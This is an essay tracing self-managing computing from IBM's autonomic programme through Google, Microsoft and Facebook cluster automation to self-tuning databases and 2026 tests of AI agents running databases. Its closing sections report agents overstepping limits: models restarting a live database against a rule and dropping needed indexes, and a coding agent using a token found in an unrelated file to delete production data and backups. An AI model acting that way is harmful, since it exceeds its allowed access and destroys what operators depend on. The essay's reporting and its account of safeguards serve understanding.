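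Researchers also could not easily tell whether their systems were getting better. David Patterson had warned the field that standard tests, or benchmarks, drive innovation and that practically all of them measured performance. Self-healing is harder to score than speed because the result depends on which faults the testers choose to cause. IBM researchers designed some early benchmarks for configuring and healing, but by 2011 Kephart judged that Patterson had been right and called for reviving the benchmarks and doing more work on every goal except self-optimising.

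Another obstacle was the mixture of products at each site. Haber and Bailey, in *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies* (2007), pointed out that every component of a website could come from a different manufacturer, in a combination that might exist nowhere else. Databases, storage systems and server managers each had their own, often incompatible, way of stating what to optimise. A self-tuning database might try to answer as many queries as possible, regardless of type. An online shop's owner would want a customer's payment to go ahead of a monthly sales report, but could not tell the database so if its maker had provided no such setting. Unity had avoided this problem because one group of researchers wrote its managers and gave them all the same language, utility functions.

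### A patch every four months

Even a single, uniform system needs someone to state its goals. Kephart gave the example of a policy that seems easy to program, updating the operating system's patches every four months. An administrator may put off a patch because an important application might not work with it, or because the machine is too busy to take down. But if the policy lets busy machines wait, the company's busiest server may never get its patches. Kephart concluded that people would have to write policies by trial and revision, and that software would have to interpret them flexibly.

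Kephart and Chess had warned that self-management would magnify mistakes in a policy, since a wrong policy affects every machine it governs. Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, in *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004), added that policies introduce a new kind of error. An administrator could type a policy correctly and the system could carry it out faithfully, but the system's interpretation could still differ from what the administrator intended.

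### What administrators did all day

Barrett and his colleagues at IBM wanted to see what work the new software would have to take over. Starting about 2002, IBM's researchers followed database and web administrators through the workday at large service centres, usually one person a day, while one researcher took notes and another filmed. They had nearly 200 hours of videotape by 2004, and by 2007 the studies covered 16 visits to six sites, including universities.

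Much of the work was rehearsal. An administrator could spend a week preparing a handful of commands for a short weekend maintenance period. One database administrator, whom the researchers called Christine, had to move some tables to a new disk area and practised on test machines with a more experienced colleague. In the final rehearsal, a script failed because she had accidentally deleted a semicolon while editing it. She and her colleague thought the script had created a faulty table, and they spent a long time trying to delete it before realising that it did not exist. Restoring the test system to its starting point took over an hour.

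Another administrator, a web specialist called Bill in the study, looked after an application that took 300 to 400 steps to install, while his simpler applications took 20 to 40.

The rest was mostly communication. Haber and Bailey report that in one troubleshooting session of two and a half hours, the administrator spent 90 percent of the time communicating with colleagues and 6 percent gathering information and running commands on the faulty system. In three episodes that Barrett's group analysed, people spent about a quarter of the time on diversions. One man could not fix a misconfigured web server until he had found the person who controlled access to the machine and persuaded her to give him access.

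*System Administrators in the Wild!*, a 2010 USENIX talk to system administrators by Eben Haber of IBM, describes George's attempt to connect a new web server, through a firewall, to a server that checked users' identities. One setting was the number of a network port. George thought the new server would use that port to send messages to the identity server, but the messages went the other way, and the firewall blocked them. The error messages did not help. The system's architect and the technical support staff could not look at the machine, so they relied on George's account, which had the direction backwards. His colleague Thad, who had his own access, eventually found the mistake and then had to convince George of it.

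A control loop would have avoided George's misunderstanding, but someone would have had to specify which traffic the firewall should allow and why, and nobody had written that down in one place. Barrett's group thought a simple drawing would have saved hours in a case like this. One administrator told them that if understanding the whole system was "a prerequisite for operating the system, we are lost".

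These administrators wrote their own scripts to watch databases, raise alarms and carry out repetitive changes, and shared them with colleagues. But they distrusted automated tools whose workings they could not see. One preferred typed commands to graphical tools because the graphical ones were buggy and showed out-of-date information, while the commands were "the most truthful and accurate". Administrators were also held personally responsible for failures. "If data is lost…that is when you write your resume," a database administrator said.

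Barrett and colleagues feared that autonomic computing would make this job harder. Research on automation in other fields had found that operators stop watching closely once they trust a system, and that designers hide details they think operators no longer need. Operators then have less routine work but more to do in a crisis, when they must take over a complex system in a state they have never seen. The researchers asked for realistic copies of live systems for rehearsing policies, a quick way to undo changes, and a gradual move from systems that advise to systems that act, which IBM's plans already included.

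The sample was small and came from big organisations, but the studies are the best evidence from the period about what self-management would have to replace. The field made little use of them. Kephart's word "extinct" overstates what happened afterwards, because the research continued outside the field that was trying to automate system management. Haber and Bailey published their guidelines in 2007, at a conference about the people who manage computer systems.

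### Whether the goal was premature

In his 2010 talk, Haber told the administrators that nine years on, IBM was not selling any "autonomic" systems, though much of its hardware and software had improved. He thought automation had let systems become as complicated as they were and had only just kept up with them. He believed self-management was possible but did not expect it soon.

He compared computing with aviation. Until the 1980s passenger jets carried a flight engineer, a third crew member who kept the aircraft's systems working. Newer planes automated or simplified that job enough for two pilots to manage. But aircraft of one model are nearly identical, change slowly, stay in service for decades and fly within known limits, while company computer systems differ from each other and change all the time. He said cars are a tamed technology too, but employers who bought cars the way they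 buy computing would ask for a Toyota Camry that holds 100 passengers and goes 500 miles an hour.

Haber's main argument was that administrators turn an organisation's goals into a working system, but no organisation writes those goals in a form that machines can read. Even a good written policy contains terms that somebody has to interpret, and sometimes negotiate with the people it affects. He therefore called self-management "AI-complete", meaning that nobody can fully solve it without a machine that understands language as people do.

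This contradicts Kephart and Chess, who had believed they could succeed without fully solving AI. It also weakens chiamarc's inference from the history, since a general AI would understand language. But some obstacles did not come from misunderstanding. The two loops that conflict over the shop's servers are both doing what people wanted, and an intelligent operator would still need to discover that both exist and get control of both.

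Defenders of the programme could argue that it had succeeded quietly, because the research moved into products. Lohman (2004), in *A DB2 That Manages Itself?*, a tutorial on IBM's DB2 database, asked whether a database could become as easy to look after as a refrigerator. DB2 already had advisers for its settings, general health and indexes, which speed up searches. *Tech Mainstays Promote Machines That Fix Themselves*, in Communications of the ACM, lists further examples. Windows Server 2008 could repair some kinds of file-system damage without help, Oracle's databases diagnosed and repaired some of their own faults, and Sun's Solaris operating system included software to predict failures. IBM had put self-healing features into WebSphere, DB2, Lotus Foundations and its Power servers.

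The reply is true but incomplete. These features saved administrators real work, but most of them managed only one product, which was the partial automation that the manifesto had said would not be enough. Several only gave advice. WebSphere's Performance Advisor, for example, collected measurements on a test system and suggested changes, which put it at the third of IBM's five levels. Not all of this came from the programme, since Kephart acknowledged that research on self-managing servers, databases and storage had been under way for decades before 2001.

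Hardware remained a weak point. Mike Shapiro, who led Sun's work on self-healing, told the magazine that the software had to connect a failing part with the programs that depended on it. It could then switch to a spare, request a time to shut down, or move the work to another server, but none of these options repaired the part.

### The 200 million workers

In 2001, Horn argued for the programme by estimating that a billion internet users would need over 200 million technical staff. The internet reached a billion users in about 2005 and roughly two billion by 2010. Dobson and his co-authors checked the forecast with a crude count and found about 260,000 IT workers in the United States.

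That count is too low. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* lists 347,200 jobs in that occupation alone in 2010. *Networking Specialist*, a careers page from Athens Tech, a college, puts network, systems and database administrators together at about 961,200 in 2008. The forecast was still wrong by a wide margin. More than 200 million Americans were online in 2010, and at Horn's ratio of one worker to five users they would have needed over 40 million staff. Adding programmers and help-desk workers would still leave the total far below that.

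Dobson and his co-authors credited consolidation with preventing the staff shortage that was supposed to make self-management unavoidable. Companies had moved their computing into large data centres, where a small staff looks after a great many machines. Self-management as IBM had described it did not prevent the shortage.

Kephart also noticed this change, which he had not foreseen. In his 2011 talk he said that companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook could "get away with" highly standardised equipment, and that outsourcing left fewer companies running their own systems. IBM had set out to manage a mix of products from many makers, which these companies largely avoided. A company that hosts ten thousand businesses on 40,000 identical machines can write one procedure for replacing a server, whereas ten thousand businesses running four servers each would need ten thousand people who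 know how to do it at three in the morning.

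## What cloud companies automated, 2007–2024

Microsoft already had software, called Autopilot, that carried out such a procedure. Its engineers built the system alongside the company's new search engine, and it had been running live clusters of computers since 2004. *Autopilot* (Isard, 2007) describes how the system installed programs on tens of thousands of computers, checked their health and repaired them. In the most efficient services, each operations employee looked after many thousands of computers and worked office hours.

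Isard called the goals of autonomic computing "more ambitious" than Microsoft's. Researchers in that field looked forward to systems that would set most of their own policies. At Microsoft, people decided which computers ran which programs and what counted as a failure, and Autopilot carried out their decisions. For repairs, it followed the recovery-oriented approach of the Berkeley and Stanford groups.

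### Reboot, reinstall or replace

Small programs called watchdogs test each computer and report that it is fine, a warning, or an error. If any watchdog reports an error, Autopilot marks the computer as faulty. It then does nothing, reboots the computer, wipes its disks and reinstalls the operating system, or marks it for replacement, depending on the error and the computer's recent history. If the computer has had no trouble for weeks, Autopilot may ignore a single error in case the fault was temporary. Repeated errors lead to a reboot, then a reinstallation and finally replacement, while a fatal disk error leads straight to replacement.

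A repaired computer goes on probation and returns to normal service once the watchdogs have found no errors for long enough. Every week or two, technicians replace dead computers with spares, which Autopilot finds on the network and sets up automatically.

Microsoft's Autopilot could repair computers without diagnosing the cause of a fault. Some computers would suddenly lose track of half their memory and slow down until somebody rebooted them. Engineers added a watchdog program that checked for this symptom, and Autopilot could then reboot the affected computers.

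Autopilot also avoided the conflicts that arise when control loops act on the same system without a common controller. Its watchdogs, the programs that detected faults, only reported them. A single program, the Device Manager, made every repair decision and limited how many computers could be under repair at once. Without that limit, a faulty watchdog could have caused a whole cluster to reboot at the same time. Isard also warned that an overloaded computer can look like a failed one, and that removing it from service can set off a cascading failure.

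Autopilot used the same machinery to update programs. Suppose a component runs on 1,000 computers in ten groups of 100. An operator gives one command, and Autopilot updates at most three groups at a time. The updated computers go on probation, so the watchdogs that catch broken machines also catch a broken program. If too few computers pass within the time limit, Autopilot restores the old version on all of them. Microsoft often ran these updates overnight with nobody watching. Changes to settings went through the same process, so Autopilot could undo those too.

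Staged updates also limit the magnified mistakes that Kephart and Chess feared. In this example, a mistake reaches at most 30 percent of the computers before the watchdogs check the results, but a mistake that no watchdog tests for will still reach all of them.

### Declaring what should run

Google's Borg went further in separating what people want from how the machines provide it. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes groups of machines called cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. An engineer submits a description of a job, including the program to run, the number of copies and the memory each copy needs. Borg finds machines with room, installs the program and starts it, typically within about 25 seconds.

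A central controller contacts every machine every few seconds. If a machine fails to answer several times, the controller marks it as down and starts new copies of its programs on other machines. If the machine later answers, the controller tells it to stop the copies that were replaced.

When hundreds of machines stop responding at once, the controller cannot tell whether they have failed or a network link has broken. Borg therefore limits how fast it starts replacement copies of the programs they were running. Copies already running continue if they lose contact with the controller. Borg's designers treated a divided network as an ordinary hazard, whereas IBM's Unity prototype had not been built to survive one.

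Borg managed whole clusters by the same principle that Burgess had used for single computers in Cfengine. Google's experience with Borg led to Kubernetes, according to the computer-science blog muratbuffalo (2017). Google released Kubernetes as open-source software in 2014, so any company could use the same method.

Suppose the web shop's owner runs the shop software on Kubernetes and declares that there should be five copies. One machine holds two of them, and it dies. A controller, which is a control loop responsible for one kind of object, compares the declared number with the actual one:

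*copies to start = 5 declared − 3 running = 2*.

When a machine running two of a program's five declared copies stops responding, Kubernetes by default waits about five minutes before replacing them, in case the machine comes back. The three surviving copies serve all the customers in the meantime. A controller then subtracts the three running copies from the declared five and orders two more, and another program picks machines with enough free memory to run them. This works regardless of why the machine failed. If the owner later changes the declared number from five to eight, the same subtraction yields three new copies, so repair and expansion use one mechanism.

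Now suppose the fault is in the program. A customer types an unusual character into the delivery address, and the order crashes any copy that tries to process it. The order stays in the queue, so another copy picks it up and crashes too. Kubernetes restarts each copy after 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes. Each copy restarts about 15 times in the first hour, and the shop is still down. Moving the copies to other machines doesn't help, because every copy has the same bug.

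The loop restores only what the owner declared, which was a program and a number of copies, so it doesn't check whether customers can pay. Programmers can add a test to the declaration that loads the payment page. Kubernetes will then send customers only to copies that pass, but it won't fix the fault in the program.

A bug that appears as soon as a new version starts does less damage, because Kubernetes replaces copies gradually. With five copies and the default settings, it keeps at least four old ones running until new ones pass their tests. If the new ones keep crashing, the update stalls. Kubernetes reports this but leaves the update in place until somebody cancels it, whereas Microsoft's Autopilot would have gone back to the old version by itself.

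Google's engineers can also test some changes in advance. Borg regularly saves a record of everything in a cell. Engineers can load this record into a simulator, which runs the real controller's code with imitation machines, and check whether a planned change would push an important job off its machines. Because the machines are imitations, the simulator tests the controller's decisions but not the programs that would run on them.

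### How much memory to ask for

An engineer who submits a job to Borg has to estimate how much memory it will need. Borg may kill a copy of the job that exceeds its memory limit, so engineers request more than they need. Google calls the unused share of the limit slack. A copy that uses 6 gigabytes of a 10-gigabyte limit has 40 percent slack.

Google built a control loop to set these limits and, confusingly, also named it Autopilot. One version starts from a cost for every possible limit *L*:

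*cost(L) = a × (readings above L) + b × (readings below L) + c if L differs from the current limit*.

The first term represents the risk of running out of memory, the second waste, and the third the disruption that a change can cause. In an invented example, a job's last 100 memory readings are 60 at 2 gigabytes, 30 at 3, nine at 4 and one at 8. Here *a* is 5, *b* is 1, and *c* is ignored for now.

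| Limit | Readings above | Readings below | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 40 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 GB | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 4 GB | 1 | 90 | **95** |
| 8 GB | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The limit with the lowest penalty is 4 gigabytes. If the current limit is 8 and a change adds a penalty of 10, moving to 4 would have a total penalty of 105, so the limit stays at 8. If *a* is 50, because a crash would be serious, 4 gigabytes has a penalty of 140 and 8 is the better choice. The real system also gives older readings less weight and adds a safety margin. It runs many variants of the calculation for each job and uses the one that would have done best on the job's history.

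This is a small utility function with its sign reversed, and people still had to choose its weights. Google's engineers tuned them on recordings of real jobs, looked for jobs that came out badly, and adjusted the tuning to count those jobs more heavily.

In *Autopilot*, Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) measured the results on 20,000 jobs, half with limits set by people and half with limits set by the software. Some of the manual limits were hard, so Borg killed a copy as soon as it exceeded its limit. Others were soft, so a copy could exceed its limit while the machine had spare memory.

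| How the limit was set | Average slack | Days on which a job lost many copies |
|---|---|---|
| By people, hard | 60% | 807 |
| By people, soft | 46% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simple statistics | 31% | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 98 |

Each row covers 5,000 jobs. The last column counts the days on which many of a job's copies were killed for running out of memory, summed over all 5,000 jobs.

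Google did not assign jobs to these groups at random, since the owners of large jobs had to agree to a change. Some jobs may have kept manual limits because their memory use was erratic. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched in the same month. Their average slack fell from 75 to 20 percent, and their idle memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Days on which a job lost at least one copy to a memory shortage fell from 348 to 48. Nearly all these jobs moved from hard to soft limits at the same time, which could explain some of the drop in such days. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because in the larger sample jobs with manual soft limits had more such days than jobs with manual hard limits.

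The saving in labour was smaller than the saving in machines. People had changed the limits on the 10,000 manual jobs only 334 times in a month. At half an hour per change, that is 167 hours, about one person's work for the month. Rzadca and colleagues thought popular services should probably be resized every two weeks or every month. Resizing all 10,000 jobs once a month would take 5,000 hours. Much of what the software took over was resizing that people should have been doing but mostly weren't.

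Google also worked to earn its engineers' trust in Autopilot. It first showed them the limits Autopilot would have chosen beside the ones they had set. It then switched small jobs over by default, with advance notice and a way to opt out. IBM's plans had described the same progression from advising to acting. By 2020, Autopilot jobs accounted for over 48 percent of the computing resources Google used.

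Engineers still had to find some faults themselves. In one case, a new version of a program leaked memory, claiming more and more without releasing any. Copies began to crash at about 17:30, and the engineer on call did not manage to raise the memory limit until 19:30. Autopilot was running only in simulation for that job. If it had been controlling the limit, it would probably have raised it in time to prevent the crashes, but the leak would have continued until an engineer restored the older version.

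### Faults that end with a technician

Facebook built FBAR (Facebook Auto-Remediation) to handle faulty servers. FBAR tried three stages of repair and opened a ticket for a technician only if all three failed. Facebook estimated early on that FBAR managed more than half of its infrastructure and did the work of about 200 full-time system administrators, while two engineers maintained it.

The comparison of two with 200 overstates how much labour the software saved, at least as the system later worked. A summary of a talk at @Scale (2022), an engineering conference, describes FBAR as a platform on which teams such as those behind Instagram and Messenger write their own repair procedures. The count should include the time of those teams and of the technicians in the data centres.

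For hardware, Facebook added RepairBrain, a program that helps choose and track repairs. The repairs can still require manual work. Another summary from @Scale (2021) describes an automated repair pipeline for servers and network equipment. When a memory module or processor needs replacing, the software queues a ticket for a data-centre engineer.

Engineers must also keep adding rules to the repair system, because new hardware and software bring new kinds of failure (Facebook, 2020, *How Facebook keeps its large-scale infrastructure hardware up and running*). These failures can occur before there are rules for them, and Facebook turned to machine learning to predict repairs.

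Data centre networks have enough spare devices and paths to hide many faults. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza et al., 2018) examines the faults that were not hidden, using seven years of records from Facebook's data centres. It counts network incidents, in which the network as a whole malfunctioned and made services slower or unavailable. MaisonBisson's *Common root causes of intra data center network incidents at Facebook* reproduces the study's list of causes.

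| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Routine maintenance, such as software upgrades | 17% |
| Failing hardware | 13% |
| Wrong configuration | 13% |
| Bugs in the devices' software | 12% |
| Accidents, such as disconnecting equipment | 11% |

Maintenance, misconfiguration and accidents together caused 41 percent of the incidents, about three times the share caused by hardware failures. These shares cover only the incidents that redundancy did not mask, so they do not measure how often devices break. They are consistent with a network that handles a failed device better than a mistaken change, which can affect the backup paths as well as the main ones.

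### Where the work went

The large companies had arguably met most of IBM's goals for their own data centres. Borg's engineers each managed a few tens of thousands of machines, and nobody needed to notice when a dead server was replaced in the middle of the night. Self-configuring and self-healing worked routinely for machines, and Google's Autopilot handled much of the self-optimising. These systems were not designed to protect themselves against attackers. This record is hard to reconcile with chiamarc's remark that engineers have little idea how to make self-managing systems.

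The other reading is that the work moved to the people who build and instruct the automation. A count of machines per operator leaves out most of them. By 2015 Google had tens of millions of lines of job descriptions for Borg, and tens of thousands of the files containing them were longer than 1,000 lines. Microsoft's application teams wrote their own watchdogs, and its engineers set Autopilot's thresholds by hand. When Google let teams replace its memory and scaling calculations with their own, the custom versions were managing 13 percent of the company's resources within three months.

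A repair procedure takes about as much work to write for ten machines as for ten thousand, so labour per machine fell a great deal. But IBM had wanted people to state business goals and leave the rest to the system. "Run five copies with 4 gigabytes each" is much closer to an instruction than to a business goal, and somebody who understands the service has to work out those numbers.

The companies could do this because they controlled both the computers and the programs that ran on them. Microsoft bought computers in a small set of standard types, by the rack. Google's machines varied a good deal in speed, memory and storage, but Borg hid most of the differences from the programs, so identical hardware helped but was not essential. It mattered more that programs could tolerate sudden failure. Isard required that Autopilot's own components could be killed at any moment, and most had no procedure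 for an orderly shutdown. He wanted customer-facing services to keep working, perhaps less well, with half of their computers down. Microsoft could ask this of its programmers because they were mostly writing new applications. Isard called this a "luxury" and described converting older programs as a challenging problem.

Large companies also saved enough to pay for the engineers. Cutting slack from 46 to 23 percent lets the same work fit into about 30 percent less memory. If memory determines how many machines are needed, a company with 10,000 of them saves about 3,000, which easily pays for a team of specialists, while the web shop with four servers saves one.

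### Companies with mixed systems

Research groups had been publishing automatic controllers for years before most data centres used them. In 2009, Bodík, Griffith and colleagues wrote in *Statistical Machine Learning Makes Automatic Control Practical for Internet Datacenters* that few data centres were automated this way. They attributed this partly to well-founded doubt that the simple models in research papers could keep up with real, changing workloads.

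*Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey conducted between late 2020 and mid-2022, which 184 of 355 invited practitioners answered, from 21 countries. Of these, 100 had worked with a system that monitors itself and adapts. When asked to describe one, 33 mentioned software that adds or removes machines as demand changes, and 28 mentioned automatic tuning. Many relied on Kubernetes or Amazon's cloud tools. Companies could now rent some of the self-management that Google and Microsoft had needed large teams to build.

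Most of these systems still involved people. Of the 100 practitioners, 19 described most of their organisation's systems as fully automated, 31 called them semi-automated, and 47 reported a mixture. One of the remaining three answered "fully-automated till first incident". Some systems only monitored and analysed, leaving any change to a person. Changes in business goals were among the less common reasons for using self-adaptation.

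Three-quarters of the 100 respondents had difficulties at least sometimes. They most often mentioned designing reliable adaptation, followed by tuning and debugging. Asked why they trusted their systems, 58 pointed to extensive testing and 22 to human supervision. Only three mentioned verification, a category that includes the mathematical proofs that researchers had put much effort into. One respondent warned that a series of automatic actions, each acceptable alone, could cause an outage worse than the original fault.

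Several answers help explain why a company with a mixture of old systems would gain less. Among those who seldom reused earlier solutions and explained why, 11 of 18 said their problems were too different from each other. Google could build one memory controller and use it across its whole fleet, but these engineers had to start again each time. One practitioner said that if a system was not designed for adaptation from the beginning, it was "a huge amount of work to implement later". Fourteen mentioned a shortage of skills or experience.

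We can infer from these answers that ordinary companies gained less. The sample probably understates the gap, because the researchers recruited through their own professional networks and about half of the participants worked at companies with more than 100 software engineers. A hospital or wholesaler that buys its software from a dozen suppliers has few people who could rewrite a program to survive a sudden restart, and it may not have the right to change the program. It can put a new website on Kubernetes, but its old accounting system may still need the administrator who knows how to start it.

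## Self-tuning databases and automatic cyber defence, 1997–2026

That old accounting system keeps its records in a database, as does almost every other program a company depends on. Databases have the longest history of self-optimising, and since 2018 Oracle has sold one that it calls "self-driving". Self-protecting has been harder, because attackers study the defences and change their methods.

### Why a database is hard to tune

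The hundreds of settings in a large database interact. Suppose an administrator gives 12 of a machine's 16 gigabytes of memory to a cache of frequently used data and lets each query use up to 64 megabytes for sorting. Both choices look reasonable, but 100 queries sorting at once can need another 6.4 gigabytes. The machine then runs out of memory and falls back on the much slower disk.

The right values also depend on the workload. A shop's database handles thousands of small orders by day and a few large reports at night, and settings that suit one can slow down the other.

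Testing every combination of database settings is impractical. Ten settings with five possible values each give 5¹⁰ combinations, about 9.8 million. At five minutes per trial, testing them all would take 93 years, and a bad trial on the live database would slow it down for customers.

In TDWI's *Using Machine Learning for Automatic Database Tuning* (2021), the database researcher Andy Pavlo traces the idea of self-tuning databases to the 1970s, when "self-adaptive" systems tried to choose indexes and split up large tables automatically.

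### Asking what an index would do

An index lets a database find rows without reading a whole table. To look up one customer's orders among a million, a database with an index on the customer number reads a handful of rows instead of all million. But each index takes up disk space, and the database has to update it whenever a new order arrives, so indexing everything would slow down recording new orders.

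*AutoAdmin Project at Microsoft Research* (Bruno, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2016) describes a project that began in 1996 with the problem of choosing which indexes a database should have, and published its first results in 1997. Its method uses the optimiser, the part of a database that estimates how much work each possible plan for running a query would take and picks one. The researchers extended the optimiser to answer "what-if" questions, such as how much work a query would take with an index that has not been built.

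An index adviser first records the queries that the database receives. It proposes indexes that might help each query, and the optimiser estimates how much work the query would take if those indexes existed. The adviser then looks for the set of indexes that saves the most work within the available disk space.

In an invented example, the shop looks up customers' orders 2,000 times a day. A lookup costs 1,000 units of work without an index and 5 with one. The shop also takes 500 new orders a day, and each costs 2 extra units to keep the index current:

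*daily saving = 2,000 × (1,000 − 5) − 500 × 2 = 1,989,000*.

An index on the delivery date would help only one monthly report. It would save 1,000 units a month but add 30,000, so the adviser leaves it out. Choosing indexes for a real database is harder because two indexes can help the same query, and their savings then overlap. Thirty candidates make more than a billion sets, so advisers take shortcuts, such as starting with the best single index and adding others one at a time.

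Microsoft shipped a tuning adviser with its SQL Server database in 1998, and IBM soon had one for DB2. Both left the decision to the administrator. In 2006 IBM automated the decision for memory by adding a manager to DB2 that estimates how much time each use of memory would save if it had a little more. The manager then moves memory from the use that would lose least to the use that would gain most, without needing an administrator's approval. Unity's arbiter had divided servers among applications in a similar way.

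The weak point of index advisers is the optimiser's estimate. In *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, Wu, Dutt and colleagues found that most of the serious mistakes followed one pattern. A database can combine two tables by taking each row from the first and looking up its matches in the second. This is fast for ten rows but very slow for a million, when reading the second table once would be faster. A new index makes each lookup seem fast, and if the optimiser also estimates ten rows where there are a million, it switches to the slow plan.

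The group ran Microsoft's adviser on 724 queries from 14 workloads, ten of them from real customers, and tuned each query separately. Total running time fell from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 queries became significantly slower. When the researchers made the adviser add one index at a time, the total running time of one customer's workload rose from 8.7 hours to 13.3.

### The indexes Azure removes

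Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database, deals with bad estimates by checking the results. According to Microsoft, the service waits for a quiet period, builds an index and compares query speeds before and after. The check takes 30 minutes to 72 hours. If queries have slowed down or not become noticeably faster, the service removes the index.

Azure had to remove around 11 percent of the indexes it created automatically because they slowed queries, according to an earlier report that Wu and colleagues cite. An adviser that didn't check for such mistakes would be hard to trust with a live shop. With the check, a mistake slows some queries for a few days at most. Das, Grbic and colleagues report in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* that the service significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

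Microsoft still limits this automation. The service does not recommend indexes for tables larger than 10 gigabytes, and it drops an index only after 90 days without use. In Azure SQL Database, customers have to switch on automatic creation and dropping of indexes. Only plan correction, which returns a query to its last good plan when a new one proves slower, runs by default.

Indexes suit automation unusually well because a wrong index slows queries but leaves the answers correct, the database can measure the slowdown within days, and removing the index reverses it.

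### OtterTune

Settings such as memory sizes have no equivalent of the what-if question, so a tuner has to try them out. OtterTune, which Pavlo and Dana Van Aken developed at Carnegie Mellon University and presented in 2017, needed fewer trials because it reused what it had learned from other databases.

It first ran the database for a few minutes and recorded its settings, its speed and hundreds of internal counters. Many counters rise and fall together, so it kept one from each group. It ranked the settings by how much they had affected speed in earlier tuning sessions and tuned the highest-ranked ones. Next it looked for the past workload whose counters most resembled the new workload's, and used the records from that workload as a starting point.

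A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicted the response time for untried settings, along with how uncertain each prediction was. Suppose it predicts 40 milliseconds for one combination, give or take 2, and 42 for another, give or take 10. The tuner can rank them by

*score = predicted time − uncertainty*,

which gives 38 for the first and 32 for the second. The lower score wins, so it tries the second, which looks slightly worse but might be much better. It measures the result, updates the model and repeats.

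In its original tests, on standard benchmarks, OtterTune needed less than an hour to reach settings comparable to a human expert's, with response times up to 94 percent shorter than under the default settings or those from other tuning tools. *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, by Van Aken, Yang and colleagues, describes a later test on a company's Oracle database, using a recording of the real workload. OtterTune improved performance by about 45 percent over the company's own configuration. This was a better test because the company had already put some effort into its settings.

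People still had to limit what automatic tuners could change. A database normally writes each completed order to disk before confirming it. Turning this off makes the database faster, but a power cut can then lose confirmed orders. A tuner that measures only speed would turn it off, so an administrator has to list the settings the tuner must leave alone. *Towards A Completely Self-Driven Dbms*, a blog post by akcube, describes how the team had to add a significant amount of manual work to its automatic pipeline.

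The researchers turned OtterTune into a company, which closed in 2024. Pavlo blamed an acquisition offer that went wrong. DBtune's *OtterTune is closed but don't let your database optimization slide* offered OtterTune's customers a replacement, so at least one competitor still saw a market. The closure is therefore weak evidence about the method, though it suggests that saving customers some computing power was not enough to keep a firm in business without a buyer.

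### Oracle's "self-driving" database

Oracle announced its Autonomous Database in 2017. It handles most of what an administrator does to keep the database software running: it installs the database, makes backups, applies security patches, adds processors when demand rises and moves the work to another machine after a failure. It can also manage indexes by building candidates that customers' queries can't yet use, testing them on recorded queries and putting into service only those that help.

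Customers still decide what the tables should contain, write the queries, load the data and choose who may see it. If the shop stores prices without recording their currency, the Autonomous Database will tune, back up and patch the database without fixing the omission. In the terms of IBM's plan, it maintains one product and leaves the business goals to people. Oracle can do this because, like Google and Microsoft, it controls both the machines and the software on them.

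### Repairing a live database

A tuner starts with a healthy database, but an administrator repairing a broken one has to find the fault, often while customers wait, and some fixes can't be undone. *DBA-Bench* tested how well this job is done by language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions step by step.

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 106 faults in running databases that used PostgreSQL, a popular open-source program. The databases had active users, business logs and thousands of measurements to search through. Each agent could inspect the database, run commands and choose its own remedy. The study compared eight automated systems with human database administrators. Six of the systems were built directly on general-purpose models, and two were specialised database agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

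| | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Found the cause, all automated runs | 32.7% |
| Fixed the problem, all automated runs | 19.6% |
| Fixed it safely, all automated runs | 12.4% |
| Fixed it safely, best automated system | 17.9% |
| Fixed it safely, human administrators | 93.4% |

The best system safely repaired 19 of the 106 databases, and the people repaired 99. The agents' main weakness was diagnosis, since they missed the cause in two-thirds of the runs. Their second was safety, as more than a third of the repairs that worked broke a safety limit. The average safe-repair rate fell from 19.6 percent on the easy scenarios to 7.6 percent on the hard ones.

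These numbers are the best support so far for chiamarc's conclusion that a general AI would struggle to run infrastructure. The systems could read any manual and write any command, yet they did far worse than people. But each system had only one attempt at each fault, and the figures date from July 2026.

*DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models in November, giving agents 454 faulty databases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 56.24 points out of 100. An agent gets 86 points for returning every database to its normal speed and writing a perfect report, and the rest for making the databases faster than before, so the score isn't the share of faults repaired. The researchers also chose faults that a reference agent had found difficult, and did not test people. D-Bot, a specialised database agent, scored only 20 with the same model. It normally only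 writes a diagnosis, so the researchers had another program turn its reports into commands, and D-Bot got no feedback on whether they worked. Among GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful or incomplete repairs, 56 percent left the database working but still slow.

The damage from a wrong command depends on the protections around the agent as well as on the model. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), a test by a company that sells database tools, put agents in charge of live PostgreSQL systems. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, tied for the top score, but on one task it violated an unstated rule against restarting the database in all five attempts, and three of those attempts broke the live system. Grok 4.7 dropped indexes that seemed unused on the main server, but a second server that held a copy of the data needed them.

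The company then replayed the changes through a stricter process. A separate model reviewed each proposed change after a rehearsal on a copy of the database, and only a conventional program could change the real one. The process blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and let through 377 of the 378 others. PostgresAI built the process with the same cases it used for the test, so the figures may overstate how well it works. The process resembles Azure's handling of indexes, except that the check comes before the change.

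Backups also limit the harm. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies, which the agent could not reach. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) used scripts to run 22 typical mistakes on four database programs. Restoring from the minimum backups recommended by the programs' makers brought back every protected row.

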